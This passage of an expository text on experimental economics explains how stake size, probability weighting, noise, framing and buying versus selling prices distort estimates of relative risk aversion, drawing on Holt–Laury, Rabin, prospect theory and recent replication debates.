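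Another way to raise the stakes is to run the experiment where money buys more. Hans Binswanger offered farmers in rural India gambles for up to a month's average income. Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata offered students in Beijing up to three months' wages. According to *Rationality on the rise* (Fehr-Duda, Bruhin and colleagues, 2010), relative risk aversion rose significantly in both experiments as payoffs went from low to substantial. Binswanger's estimates of r were above 0.32 and especially high for the large gambles. These two experiments matter for the case against a constant r because they do not depend on Holt and Laury's list, on American students or on a few dozen people at the top scale.

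The level of risk aversion in the Beijing study is harder to interpret. Kachelmeier and Shehata asked people for the lowest price at which they would sell a lottery, and people ask high prices for things they own, which makes them look less risk averse. Their participants looked risk seeking at low stakes, and less so as the prizes grew. The comparison across stakes is still valid because they asked the same question at every level, but the estimate of r at any one level is unreliable.

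Television game shows provide a third source, with prizes of up to a million dollars. Contestants also become more cautious as the sums rise. But they play once in their lives, under time pressure and in front of a large audience, and Fehr-Duda and colleagues think their overall willingness to take risks is probably not typical.

### Letting r rise with the payoff

If no single r fits both $2 and $180, the obvious fix is to use a utility function whose relative risk aversion changes with x. Holt and Laury first considered constant absolute risk aversion, U(x) = −exp(−ax). With a = 0.2, it predicts five safe choices at the base payoffs, which is about right. At 20 times the base, it predicts nine, but people made six. The function multiplies a by x, so raising every payoff 20-fold has the same effect as raising a, the person's absolute risk aversion, 20-fold.

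They needed something between this function and a constant r, and used a combination of the two called the power-expo function:

U(x) = [1 − exp(−a·x^(1−r))] / a

The marginal utility is U′(x) = (1−r)·x^(−r)·exp(−a·x^(1−r)). Working out −x·U″/U′ from this gives

relative risk aversion = r + a(1−r)·x^(1−r)

When a is 0, relative risk aversion is r at every payoff. When r is 0, the function has the constant absolute risk aversion that failed above. Holt and Laury fitted the function, together with a term for choice errors, to the share of safe choices in each row at the four paid scales. They got r = 0.269 and a = 0.029, and the fitted curves follow the averages closely at all four scales.

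The table applies these two numbers to several sums. The last two columns show what a 50% chance of each sum is worth under the fitted function and under a constant r of 0.3.

| Sum | Relative risk aversion at that sum | Value of a 50% chance, power-expo | Value of a 50% chance, constant r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 0.30 | $0.76 | $0.74 |
| $40 | 0.58 | $13 | $15 |
| $180 | 1.2 | $43 | $67 |
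| $1,000 | 3.6 | $75 | $371 |
| $100,000 | 96 | $77 | $37,150 |

At $2 the two functions agree, so a researcher with only the base payoffs could not tell them apart. At $180 the function with constant r overvalues the lottery by more than half, because r was estimated with small prizes and then applied to prizes 90 times as large.

The last two rows lie outside the data, which stop at $346.50, and the power-expo function fails badly there. Its utility can never exceed 1/a, or about 34.5, so a 50% chance of any enormous prize is worth about $77, whether the prize is $10,000 or $10 million. Holt and Laury claim a good fit only from several dollars to several hundred, and the claim holds within that range. But a pension fund that applied the formula to members' savings would get a relative risk aversion of 96 at $100,000, and would advise everyone to avoid shares entirely. The constant r would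 give a more sensible-looking answer with no better evidence behind it. A good fit at the stakes in the data is not evidence of a good fit at larger ones, so the fund needs to ask about sums as large as those it manages, even if it can't pay them out.

### Rabin's calibration theorem

So far x has meant the payoff alone. Models of saving and investment usually take x to be total wealth, as expected utility theory traditionally does, and then the trouble with small stakes is much worse. The economist Matthew Rabin proved in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000) that a person who turns down a small favourable bet at every level of wealth must also turn down large bets that almost anyone would accept. The theorem assumes only that the utility function increases and that each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before. These examples, all coin tosses, come from his companion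 essay, *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (2000).

| If a person always turns down | then the person also turns down |
|---|---|
| lose $100 or gain $101 | lose $10,000 or gain any sum |
| lose $100 or gain $105 | lose $2,000 or gain any sum |
| lose $100 or gain $110 | lose $1,000 or gain any sum |
| lose $1,000 or gain $1,050 | lose $20,000 or gain any sum |
| lose $1,000 or gain $1,250 | lose $6,000 or gain any sum |

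Many people would turn down the bets on the left, but almost nobody would refuse a coin toss that loses $1,000 on tails and pays $1 billion on heads.

The proof is short, and Cox and Sadiraj, in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion*, give a version that needs only arithmetic. Take the third row. Turning down the bet at wealth w means that the $110 gain adds no more utility than the $100 loss removes:

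u(w+110) − u(w) ≤ u(w) − u(w−100)

Because each extra dollar adds less than the last, the left side is at least 110 times the marginal utility at w+110. The right side is at most 100 times the marginal utility at w−100. It follows that

u′(w+110) ≤ (10/11) · u′(w−100)

The two points are $210 apart, so every $210 of extra wealth cuts the value of one more dollar by at least an eleventh. If a dollar at the present level of wealth is worth 1 unit of utility, the first $210 gained adds at most 210 units, the next $210 at most 210 × 10/11, and so on. Even an infinite gain adds no more than 210 × 11 = 2,310 units. A dollar is worth more as wealth falls, so the first $210 lost reduces utility by at least 210 units, the second by at least 210 × 1.1, and the eighth by at least 210 × 1.1^7. Losing all eight, or $1,680, reduces utility by at least 2,401 units, which is more than any gain can add. The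 person therefore refuses to risk $1,680 on a coin toss for any prize. Rabin's own argument is tighter and brings the figure down to $1,000.

The person only has to refuse the small bet over a limited range of wealth. Rabin shows that someone who turns down a 50-50 bet to lose $100 or gain $105 whenever their wealth is below $350,000 will, with $340,000, also turn down a 50-50 bet to lose $4,000 or gain $635,670.

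A dislike of gambles for $10 or $100 can't come from the declining value of extra wealth. If it did, the same people would be too risk averse to make any serious financial decision. People who judged gambles by their effect on total wealth would be almost exactly risk neutral in a laboratory. When people aren't, the r that a researcher calculates from their answers reflects something else, and it should not go into a model of lifetime savings. Wakker's r of 20 is an example.

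Cox and Sadiraj accept the theorem but not Rabin's conclusion that it discredits expected utility theory. The theory's axioms do not specify what the prizes are. If utility depends on income from the gamble instead of final wealth, the person's wealth drops out, and refusing the small bet at every level of wealth amounts to refusing it once, so the chain of $210 steps can't start. In their example, utility is y^0.9 for a gain of y dollars above $1 and a straight line below that. A person with this function needs a gain of at least $149 to accept a 50% chance of losing $100, so this person refuses the bet in the third row. The same person will risk $1,680 for a gain of $3,412, which is cautious but not absurd.

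This reply is logically sound, but it is a bigger concession than it seems, because counting income instead of wealth is the same as measuring outcomes from a reference point, which prospect theory introduced as a departure from the traditional approach. The data still favour counting income. After Holt and Laury's participants won $77 in the high-stakes task, their choices in the final base-payoff task showed no consistent change (21 made the same number of safe choices as at the start, 11 made more and 14 made fewer).

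Rabin's preferred explanation of small-stakes caution is loss aversion, which makes a coin toss for $100 unattractive without implying anything about a coin toss for a fortune. Several papers had claimed that loss aversion disappears when the stakes are small, but Bleichrodt et al. (2023), in *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size*, found it to be significant at both small and high stakes. Loss aversion cannot fully explain the caution, though, because people were also risk averse in Holt and Laury's lotteries, which contain no losses. Cox and Sadiraj also construct a version of Rabin's argument that uses only gains. Suppose a person always prefers a sure x to a coin toss between x − 75 and x + 110, for every x above $75. Under prospect theory with Tversky and Kahneman's probability weights, that person must prefer a sure $6,000 to a coin toss between $4,000 and any sum,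 however large. Cox and Sadiraj leave open whether anyone has the preference assumed at the start. Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, likewise show that arguments like Rabin's apply to non-expected-utility theories in general, so changing the theory does not by itself make it safe to extrapolate from small-stakes answers.

### Do the stakes change the utility or the weights?

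Larger stakes could change lottery choices in two ways. The value function v could bend more at large sums, which is how Holt and Laury treat the effect, or people could weight the same probability differently when more money depends on it. Prospect theory allows only the first, since its weights depend on probabilities, not payoffs.

Fehr-Duda and colleagues tested this in Beijing in 2005 with 153 students and 56 lotteries, which they put in random order. Half the lotteries were for low stakes, between 4 and 55 yuan, and half for high stakes, between 65 and 950 yuan. Each student played one low-stakes and one high-stakes decision for money, and the average student had about 700 yuan a month to spend. For each lottery, a list of 20 sure amounts gave a certainty equivalent. The researchers fitted the value function x^α and the weighting function

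w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1−p)^γ)

and let each parameter differ between low and high stakes. Here δ mostly sets the height of the curve and γ its slope.

For gains, α hardly moved. It was 0.467 at low stakes and 0.047 higher at high stakes. But δ fell from 1.30 to 0.98. Put back into the formula, the estimates give these weights:

| Stated chance of the higher payoff | Weight at low stakes | Weight at high stakes |
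|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.72 | 0.69 |

People became more cautious about large prizes because they treated the chance of winning as smaller. The effect came entirely from about 73% of the students. The other 27% came close to maximizing the average payoff, and higher stakes did not change their choices. When the same lotteries were presented as losses from a sum the students had been given, higher stakes had no consistent effect.

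The result has a weak spot. The change in α has a standard error of 0.158, three times the change itself, so the data leave room for a sizeable change in curvature in either direction. The choice of value function may matter too, because x^α makes certainty equivalents grow in exact proportion to the stakes, and any departure from proportion then has to show up in the weights. Bouchouicha and Vieider replaced it with a logarithmic function,

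v(x) = (1/γ) · log(1 + γx)

where γ is now a parameter of the value function. Its relative risk aversion is γx/(1 + γx), which starts near 0 and rises towards 1 but never passes it, so it can't reach anything like the 96 of the power-expo function. In their first experiment, with real payments for gains, they reproduced the downward shift in the weights when they used x^α, and it disappeared when they used the logarithm. In their second, hypothetical experiment, the logarithm fitted better than the alternatives but some of the shift remained. Against this, Fehr-Duda and colleagues report that their own conclusion also held with the more flexible power-expo function, so the choice of function does not explain everything.

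Khaw, Li and Woodford's *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* offers a different explanation, one that doesn't rely on preferences. It assumes that people perceive numbers imprecisely and adjust their bids for lotteries to allow for this. The paper uses that assumption to explain how bids depart from risk neutrality, and how the departures vary with the probability and with gains or losses. If the explanation is right, part of what looks like rising risk aversion reflects how people read large figures.

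It is unresolved whether the effect of stakes comes from the utility function or the probability weights, and the answer affects how to correct an estimate for the size of the stakes. If the effect comes from the utility function, a correction worked out with 50% lotteries will also hold for 10% ones. If it comes from the weights, the correction won't carry over, because in the Beijing estimates higher stakes reduce the weight on a 10% chance by nearly a quarter and the weight on a 90% chance by only a twentieth.

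## Choosing the probabilities

After fixing the amounts, a researcher has to choose the probability of each payoff. Under expected utility theory, the probabilities do not affect the estimate, because a person has the same r at every probability. But prospect theory replaces each stated probability with a decision weight, so the probabilities chosen can make the same person look risk seeking or very risk averse.

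### One person at three probabilities

Imagine a person with linear utility, for whom $100 is worth exactly twice as much as $50. If this person took probabilities at face value, they would be risk neutral. Instead they weight them with Tversky and Kahneman's function and its median parameter for gains, 0.61. Since their utility has no curvature, their certainty equivalent for a chance p of $100 is w(p) times $100. For a 10% chance, 0.1^0.61 is 0.245 and 0.9^0.61 is 0.938, so

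w(0.1) = 0.245 / (0.245 + 0.938)^(1/0.61) = 0.245 / 1.318 = 0.186

and the lottery is worth about $19 to them. The same steps give about $42 for a 50% chance and $71 for a 90% chance.

A researcher who assumes expected utility knows only these certainty equivalents (CE). Setting CE equal to 100 · p^(1/(1−r)) and solving for r gives

r = 1 − ln(p) / ln(CE/100)

| Chance of $100 | Average payoff | Certainty equivalent | Estimated r | Holt and Laury's label |
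|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 | $19 | −0.37 | risk loving |
| 50% | $50 | $42 | 0.20 | slightly risk averse |
| 90% | $90 | $71 | 0.69 | very risk averse |

All three rows describe the same person, who makes no mistakes. The r from one row also predicts the valuations in the other rows badly. Using the r of 0.69 from the 90% lottery, a researcher would expect this person to value a 10% chance of $100 at 6 cents, but the person values it at $19.

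The estimate changes sign at a chance of about 34%, where w(p) equals p. A study will classify this person as risk seeking if it uses only smaller chances and as risk averse if it uses only larger ones. The Eckel–Grossman menu and Crosetto and Filippin's version of the investment task both use only 50% chances, so both will classify this person as risk averse.

### The fourfold pattern

The pattern reverses for losses. With Tversky and Kahneman's median parameter for losses, 0.69, the same person finds a 10% chance of losing $100 as bad as losing $17 for certain, and a 90% chance as bad as losing $77.

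| | 10% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Winning $100 | worth $19, average $10: risk seeking | worth $71, average $90: risk averse |
| Losing $100 | as bad as −$17, average −$10: risk averse | as bad as −$77, average −$90: risk seeking |

Psychologists call this the fourfold pattern. It explains how one person can buy both lottery tickets and insurance, since the buyer overweights the small probabilities in each. It also implies that someone facing a nearly certain loss will gamble to avoid it, even on poor terms. Uri Simonsohn, a behavioural scientist who writes for the research-methods blog Data Colada, estimates that dozens and possibly hundreds of studies have replicated these patterns.

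The bottom left cell matters most for a pension fund because a severe fall in share prices is an unlikely loss. A fund that asks its members only about coin tosses for gains collects no answers for that cell.

### What the Holt–Laury list measures

In the Holt–Laury list, only the probabilities change from row to row. The row where a person switches therefore depends on both how they value money and how they weight probabilities, and the list cannot separate the two.

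The weighting makes the person with linear utility look as if their utility were curved. Option A pays at least $1.60, plus another $0.40 if the higher payoff comes up, so it is worth 1.60 + 0.40·w(p). Option B is worth 0.10 + 3.75·w(p). B is better when w(p) exceeds 1.50/3.35, or 0.448. In row 5, w(0.5) is 0.421, so the person takes A. In row 6, w(0.6) is 0.474, so they take B. They have made five safe choices, which puts r between 0.15 and 0.41. Without the weighting, they would have made four safe choices.

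A second person who weights outcomes by their stated probabilities and has an r of 0.28 also makes five safe choices. Both people get the same score on the list, but they value other lotteries very differently.

| Chance of $100 | Linear utility with weighting | r = 0.28 without weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $19 | $4 |
| 50% | $42 | $38 |
| 90% | $71 | $86 |

The economists Andreas Drichoutis and Jayson Lusk have made this objection to the list, arguing that it is better suited to measuring probability weighting than the curvature of utility. They propose combining it with a second list that holds the probabilities fixed and varies the payoffs. Two lists give two equations for two unknowns, but the probabilities still need to be far apart. The two people in the table differ by only $4 at a 50% chance, so a second list built on coin tosses would barely distinguish them. Certainty equivalents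 at 10% and 90% would distinguish them easily, and a researcher who had both for the first person could recover the linear utility and the weighting parameter of 0.61 exactly.

### The common ratio and common consequence effects

A researcher can also test expected utility without estimating r, by changing the probabilities in a way that should leave every choice the same. The economist Maurice Allais proposed two such tests in 1953. Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 version of one of them, the common ratio problem, has two choices.

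| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | A: $3,000 for certain | B: 80% chance of $4,000 |
| Choice 2 | C: 25% chance of $3,000 | D: 20% chance of $4,000 |

C and D are A and B with every chance of winning cut to a quarter. Under expected utility, this multiplies the value of both options by 0.25, so anyone who prefers A should prefer C. Choosing A implies that r is above 0.22, and choosing D implies that it is below 0.22. But 80% of Kahneman and Tversky's participants chose A, and 65% chose D.

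The person with linear utility makes the same two choices. To them B is worth $2,430, less than the certain $3,000, while C is worth $872 and D $1,043. Moving from an 80% chance to certainty raises the decision weight from 0.61 to 1, but moving from 20% to 25% raises it only from 0.26 to 0.29, which is too little to make up for the smaller prize.

In the common consequence problem, people choose between A, which is $1 million for certain, and B′, which is an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also choose between C, an 11% chance of $1 million, and D, a 10% chance of $5 million. A and B′ share an 89% chance of $1 million, and replacing it with an 89% chance of nothing turns them into C and D. People who maximize expected utility therefore choose either A and C or B′ and D. The common consequence effect is the tendency to choose A and D.

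The same weights produce this effect in someone with an r of 0.8, but not in the person with linear utility, who takes B′ and D because $5 million is so much more money. At an r of 0.8, $5 million has 1.38 times the utility of $1 million, and B′ is worth 0.98 times as much as A, so this person takes A. Without the weighting, B′ would be worth 1.03 times as much as A, and they would take it. The difference comes mainly from the 1% chance of nothing, which gets a weight of about 9%.

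### Preference or noise?

Random mistakes can imitate the common ratio effect. Suppose a person obeys expected utility, slightly prefers A to B, and adds a random error to the value of each option before choosing. Cutting the probabilities to a quarter cuts the difference in value to a quarter, but the errors stay the same size. If the errors follow a bell curve and the person picks A 80% of the time, they will pick C, the scaled-down version of A, only 58% of the time. A researcher would see the riskier option's share rise from 20% to 42% and might conclude that the person weights probabilities.

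To avoid this problem, Christina McGranaghan, Kirby Nielsen and colleagues asked for valuations instead of choices in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (2024). For example, a participant states what sure amount is as good as an 80% chance of $30, and then what amount at a 40% chance is as good as a 32% chance of $30. Under expected utility, the two amounts are equal. Errors in individual answers cancel out across people if they average zero. Among 900 participants, the researchers found no systematic common ratio preference. They then gave the same people ordinary choices and showed how noise can generate the common ratio effect in people without the preference.

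Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, dispute this conclusion, pointing out that it depends on where the errors occur. If a person's utility for money varies from moment to moment, but they apply it correctly to both options, dividing the probabilities by four leaves the choice frequencies unchanged. A rise in the riskier option's share would then be evidence against expected utility.

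They also show that valuations can be biased. A person with r = 0.5 has utility proportional to the square root of the payoff, so an 80% chance of $100 has a utility of 8 and is worth $64 for certain. If an error moves this 8 up or down by 0.5 with equal chances, the person says $72.25 or $56.25, averaging $64.25. When both probabilities are divided by four, the person instead names the amount for which a 25% chance is as good as a 20% chance of $100. The same error is then four times as large relative to the lottery's utility, so the person says $100 or $36, averaging $68. The average valuation rises by almost $4, in the direction of the common ratio effect, even though the person obeys expected utility. Only risk-neutral people are free of this bias.

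Echenique and Tserenjigmid propose a stricter test that uses choices. It counts an experiment as evidence for the effect only if at least half the people choose A and at least half choose D, with a clear majority in at least one of the two. In the example with errors, the person chooses A 80% of the time but D only 42% of the time, so the test would correctly find no effect. Of 143 published common ratio experiments, 41% pass this test and 7% show the reverse effect, while a simple comparison of shares finds the common ratio effect in 79%. In McGranaghan and colleagues' 2024 data, the strict test finds the effect in 10% of cases and its reverse in another 10%.

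The strict test works for one person or for people with similar preferences, but it can still give the wrong answer for a mixed group. Kahneman and Tversky's figures, 80% for A and 35% for C, could come from a group that obeys expected utility. Suppose that 65% of the group prefer A and C, always choose A and choose C 54% of the time. The other 35% prefer B and D, choose A by mistake 43% of the time and never choose C. This would produce the same figures, but the first part of the group would have to make mistakes only when the probabilities are low, and the second part only when they are high. A real preference that violates expected utility is a simpler explanation for this experiment.

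*Common ratio and common consequence effects arise from true preferences* also attributes the effects to preference. It separates preference from noise within each person, without assuming a particular model of errors, and finds that some people's preferences fit both effects.

### Where in the range of probabilities the effects appear

Part of the disagreement comes from the probabilities researchers used. *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) combines data from 143 common ratio experiments and 81 common consequence experiments. About a third of the common ratio experiments used exactly Kahneman and Tversky's probabilities, and 42% of the common consequence experiments used Allais's. The table gives the percentage of people who showed each effect minus the percentage who showed its reverse.

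| | Original probabilities | All other probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Common ratio | 30 points | 19 points |
| Common consequence | 17 points | −3 points |

Away from Allais's own numbers, the common consequence effect disappears and even reverses slightly on average.

McGranaghan and colleagues then ran an experiment with 2,102 people and 20 combinations of probabilities. The chance of the larger prize in the riskier lottery was 30%, 50%, 80% or 90%, and the common ratio ranged from 0.1 to 0.8. One set of tasks used these options:

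- A: $27 for certain
- B: a 90% chance of $35
- B′: a 90% chance of $27 and a 9% chance of $35
- C: a 10% chance of $27
- D: a 9% chance of $35

A and B with C and D make a common ratio problem, and replacing B with B′ makes it a common consequence problem. B′ is the same as a 90% chance of getting A and a 10% chance of getting B, so comparing B with B′ shows whether people like mixing a sure amount with a lottery. Participants stated the larger prize that would make two options equally good, and the researchers compared these prizes across tasks.

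The common ratio preference was strongest when the ratio was small and disappeared at ratios of 0.5 and 0.8. The common consequence preference was small when the chance of the larger prize was high and became a substantial reverse preference when that chance was low. People liked mixtures almost throughout. The results agree with those of Kahneman, Tversky and Allais at the probabilities they chose. Over much of the rest of the range, the average person showed a modest common ratio preference, a reversed common consequence preference and a liking for mixtures.

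Prospect theory with Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function cannot produce that combination, and neither can the other leading alternatives to expected utility that McGranaghan and colleagues checked. The researchers propose a model in which people trade off the total chance of winning something against the expected value of the winnings. People also vary a great deal, and the most common pattern accounted for only 15% of observations. The researchers attribute about half the variation in valuations to real differences between people and the rest to noise.

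These results mean that Tversky and Kahneman's function corrects r for probability weighting more reliably near the probabilities that psychologists have studied most. A correction that works for a choice between a sure $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000 may fail for a choice between a sure amount and a three-outcome lottery.

The probabilities also determine whether a study can detect the effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid tested 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities on an imaginary person who follows prospect theory exactly. Only 383 (10.5%) made the person switch from A to D, and in all 383 the sure amount was within 20% of the lottery's average payoff. When the two are further apart, the person chooses the better option both times, so the choices look consistent with expected utility. A researcher who picks the numbers arbitrarily will usually find no effect, even in a person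 who follows prospect theory.

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, asked 267 people to make 13 lottery choices and gave those choices to an AI model, which then predicted 13 new choices by the same people with 74% accuracy. People who showed Allais-type patterns more often were harder to predict, and the difficulty was greater when the model worked from their written descriptions of their preferences instead of their choices.

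### Choosing and valuing give different answers

McGranaghan and colleagues asked people for valuations, while Kahneman and Tversky asked them to make choices, and researchers have known since the 1970s that the two methods can give conflicting results. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) uses evidence from 323 earlier experiments and 424 comparisons from McGranaghan and colleagues' two studies. More people chose the safer option than their valuations implied in 72% of the earlier experiments and 80% of the comparisons. The usual interpretation is that choosing makes people more risk averse.

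Noise can produce this gap too. O'Donoghue and colleagues estimate that choices vary about twice as much as valuations, and random errors push the share of people who pick either option towards a half. If valuations imply that 30% prefer the safer option, a noisier choice task will give a figure closer to 50%, so more people will seem cautious. If preferences are stable, and errors and preferences are symmetric and unrelated to each other, the two shares should still fall on the same side of a half. Only 20% of the earlier experiments and 12% of the newer ones differ significantly from that prediction.

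The newer data contain both a choice and a valuation from each person, which allows a more powerful test. O'Donoghue and colleagues split the data into 84 groups, each with one valuation task and several related choices, and assumed that preferences and errors both follow bell curves. In about 80% of the groups, they rejected the hypothesis that choices and valuations reflect the same average preferences. Choices were more cautious in about half the groups and valuations in the other half.

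The gap between choices and valuations depends on the probabilities. When a sure amount is compared with a simple lottery that has a 30% chance of winning, their fitted line implies that people need a prize about $11 larger to accept the lottery in a choice than in a valuation. The difference falls to about $7 at a 50% chance, and at 90% people need a prize about $1 smaller in a choice. When both options are lotteries, as in C and D, the gap depends on the common ratio. Valuations are more cautious by about $3 of prize money at a ratio of 0.1, and choices are more cautious by about $8 at a ratio of 0.8. These figures are averages from a regression across very different problems, and the valuations were lopsided, which the bell-curve assumption does not allow for. The signs and the trend are therefore more reliable than the dollar amounts.

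This weakens any comparison between a study that asks people to choose and one that asks them to value, unless both use similar probabilities. In the worked example, the $19, $42 and $71 were certainty equivalents, and a researcher who looked for the same amounts through separate choices might not find them. O'Donoghue and colleagues recommend collecting both kinds of answer from the same people. If a researcher can collect only one, their results suggest that valuations are more precise, although they note that the framing of a question may bias either kind.

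### Lotteries without risk

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested whether the pattern attributed to probability weighting also appears when nothing is random. Participants imagined 100 boxes, of which 10 held $25 and 90 held nothing. In the lottery version, they received the contents of one box drawn at random. In the other version, which Oprea calls a mirror, they received the total in all the boxes divided by 100, which is $2.50 for certain.

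A mirror involves no risk, so neither risk attitude nor probability weighting should affect its value. But people valued mirrors almost exactly as they valued the lotteries. They overvalued the mirror of an unlikely gain and undervalued the mirror of a likely one, as if they were weighting probabilities. Loss aversion appeared in mirrors that could not produce a loss. People who showed these patterns strongly in mirrors also showed them strongly in lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of the behaviour behind prospect theory comes from mistakes in working out a complicated value. On this view, the r of −0.37 in the worked example would measure how hard the person found the question.

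Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed the data in a comment on Oprea's paper, and Simonsohn summarised the case on Data Colada. Oprea's participants answered four comprehension questions about a lottery and four about a mirror, each with three possible answers, and 75% got at least one wrong. Among the 25% who made no errors, the median person valued mirrors at their average payoff and lotteries in line with prospect theory. About 21% of all participants valued some prospect below a strictly worse one, for example a 90% chance of $25 below a 10% chance of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Among people without comprehension errors the rate was 12.4%, still higher than the overall rate in any of the earlier studies.

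Banki and colleagues argue that confusion can look like probability weighting. Someone who answers a price list carelessly tends to land near the middle of the scale, which is far above the average payoff for a 10% chance of $100 and far below it for a 90% chance. Suppose that 78% of a sample are risk neutral and 22% answer at random, averaging $50. The sample's mean valuation of a 10% chance is then $19, the same as that of the person in the worked example. But the sample's mean is $81 for a 90% chance and $50 for a 50% chance, compared with that person's $71 and $42. Careless answers like these can therefore look like overweighting of small chances, but they cannot produce the caution that people show about coin tosses. They also have little effect on the median, which would stay at $10 in this sample, and the $14 that Tversky and Kahneman reported for a 5% chance of $100 was a median.

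In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answered that the result depends on using the median. Among the same error-free participants, the mean valuations of mirrors still follow the prospect-theory pattern, and tests that do not rely on the mean show it too. In a later reply, Oprea added that errors on mirrors lean strongly towards this pattern, which the median does not show. Simonsohn's objection applies here too, because careless answers near the middle of a scale lean in the same direction and affect the mean most. The mean among error-free participants therefore supports Oprea less than it first seems to, especially since 12.4% of them still gave incoherent answers.

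Both sides accept that errors can look like probability weighting in some designs, and that experimenters have paid too little attention to this. In a short reply to the blog, Oprea also rejected the idea that the paper dismisses prospect theory, which has always been a description of behaviour. The two sides disagree about what the theory describes, and about whether Oprea's participants were so much more confused than those in earlier experiments that their mistakes reveal little about that earlier work.

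Wu has since compared lotteries with mirrors in choices between two options. Careless answers in such choices push each option's share towards 50%, whereas on a price scale they push answers towards the middle. People took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones with lotteries, but showed no such difference with mirrors. This is evidence of a real attitude to probabilities, although only about half the participants took the 10% lottery, which random answers would also produce.

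Researchers can use the same approach to check a surprising estimate. If someone values a 10% chance of $100 at $19, researchers can offer them a choice between that lottery and a sure $15 several times, mixed in with other questions. A person who answers carelessly will take the lottery about half the time, while a person who really overweights small chances will take it nearly always.

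## Wording the options and laying out the list

Two researchers can use the same stakes and probabilities and still get different estimates for the same person. One may describe a payoff as a gain and the other as a loss, or their lists may have different amounts in the middle row. Under expected utility theory, neither difference should affect the estimate. Under prospect theory, wording can matter because it can move the reference point, but the theory has no term for the layout of a list.

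### Gains and losses

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice*, asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read the outcomes described as lives saved, and another read them described as deaths.

| Wording | Sure programme | Risky programme | More popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people are saved | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | sure, 72% |
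| Lives lost | 400 people die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | risky, 78% |

Both rows describe the same programmes, but the share choosing the sure one fell from 72% to 22%.

Prospect theory predicts the reversal. With the 1992 median parameters, which come from choices about money, the risky programme is as good as saving 174 people for certain when the outcomes are described as lives saved. The sure programme saves 200, so the theory predicts that people choose it. When the outcomes are described as deaths, the risky programme is as bad as 313 certain deaths. The sure programme leads to 400, so the theory predicts that people choose the risky one.

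Psychologists have reported the effect in hundreds of papers. FORRT's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists four replications, all successful. In one of them, Otterbring and colleagues found the effect for both a real disease and a hypothetical one. Another concerned people's preferences for information rather than a disease. A success in the atlas means that the effect reappeared, but not necessarily that it was as large as 50 percentage points.

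The psychologist David Mandel suggested that the framing effect comes from ambiguous language, since "200 people will be saved" can be read as "at least 200". In *Exactly*, a Data Colada post, Joe and Leif (2013) reported a replication that used precise wording and still found the effect.

The same change of wording can reverse the sign of r. If a researcher offers a 50% chance of $100, someone who follows prospect theory with the median parameters values it at $37, which gives an r of 0.30. If the researcher instead hands over $100 and offers a gamble with a 50% chance of losing it, the possible final payoffs are the same, but this person finds the gamble as bad as losing $41 for certain. They would be equally satisfied with keeping $59, so a researcher who counts only final payoffs gets an r of −0.32. A pension fund faces this choice of wording whenever it describes a portfolio, because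 "a 70% chance of reaching your target" and "a 30% chance of falling short" are the same forecast.

### Buying and selling prices

Researchers often ask people to put a price on a lottery. A seller owns the lottery and states the lowest price they would accept, while a buyer states the highest price they would pay. In the usual procedure, called BDM after Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, a random draw sets the sale price. The seller sells if the draw is above their stated price and otherwise keeps the lottery. The stated price affects whether the sale happens but not how much the seller receives, so the seller's best strategy is to state their true value.

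In practice, people ask more to sell a lottery than they would pay to buy it. If someone wants $60 for a 50% chance of $100 but would pay only $40 for it, their r is −0.36 as a seller and 0.24 as a buyer. The gap is typical for consumer products too, but lotteries have a clearly defined normative value. Yechiam, Ashby and Pachur (2016) use that value in *Who's biased?* to examine whether buyers or sellers are more biased. Holt and Laury knew that buying and selling prices differ, so they asked for choices instead.

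One explanation is loss aversion. The seller counts giving up the lottery as a loss and asks for more, while the buyer counts the money spent as a loss and offers less. If so, the most loss-averse people should show the widest gaps between selling and buying prices. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023) found little support for this prediction in surveys of 4,000 American adults, reported in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*.

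Mistakes are another explanation. An experimenter can look for them by including a lottery that pays $2 for certain, which is worth $2 to everyone whatever their attitude to risk. James (2011), in *Incentive compatible elicitation procedures*, describes an earlier experiment that did this. Buyers who misvalued the lottery tended to look risk averse, and sellers who misvalued it tended to look risk seeking. People who valued it correctly were more likely to be indistinguishable from risk neutral.

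James then had 56 students state probabilities instead of prices. In one version, students who held cash stated how likely a $2 prize would have to be for them to exchange the cash for the lottery. On average, their answers were 10.2% away from the risk-neutral answer in the early rounds and 7.2% away in the late rounds. In a reversed version, where students received cash for agreeing to pay out the lottery, the distance fell from 9.8% to 5.3%. Students who failed the check were further from risk neutrality in the early rounds, but this link disappeared in the later rounds. So at stakes of $2, part of what looks like risk attitude is unfamiliarity with the procedure, which practice rounds reduce.

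### Does the ranking of people survive?

A gap between buying and selling prices would matter little if it were the same for everyone, because a researcher could subtract it and the most cautious person in one procedure would still be the most cautious in the other. Isaac and James (2000) tested this in *Just Who Are You Calling Risk Averse?* by estimating r for the same people from a sealed-bid auction and from selling prices.

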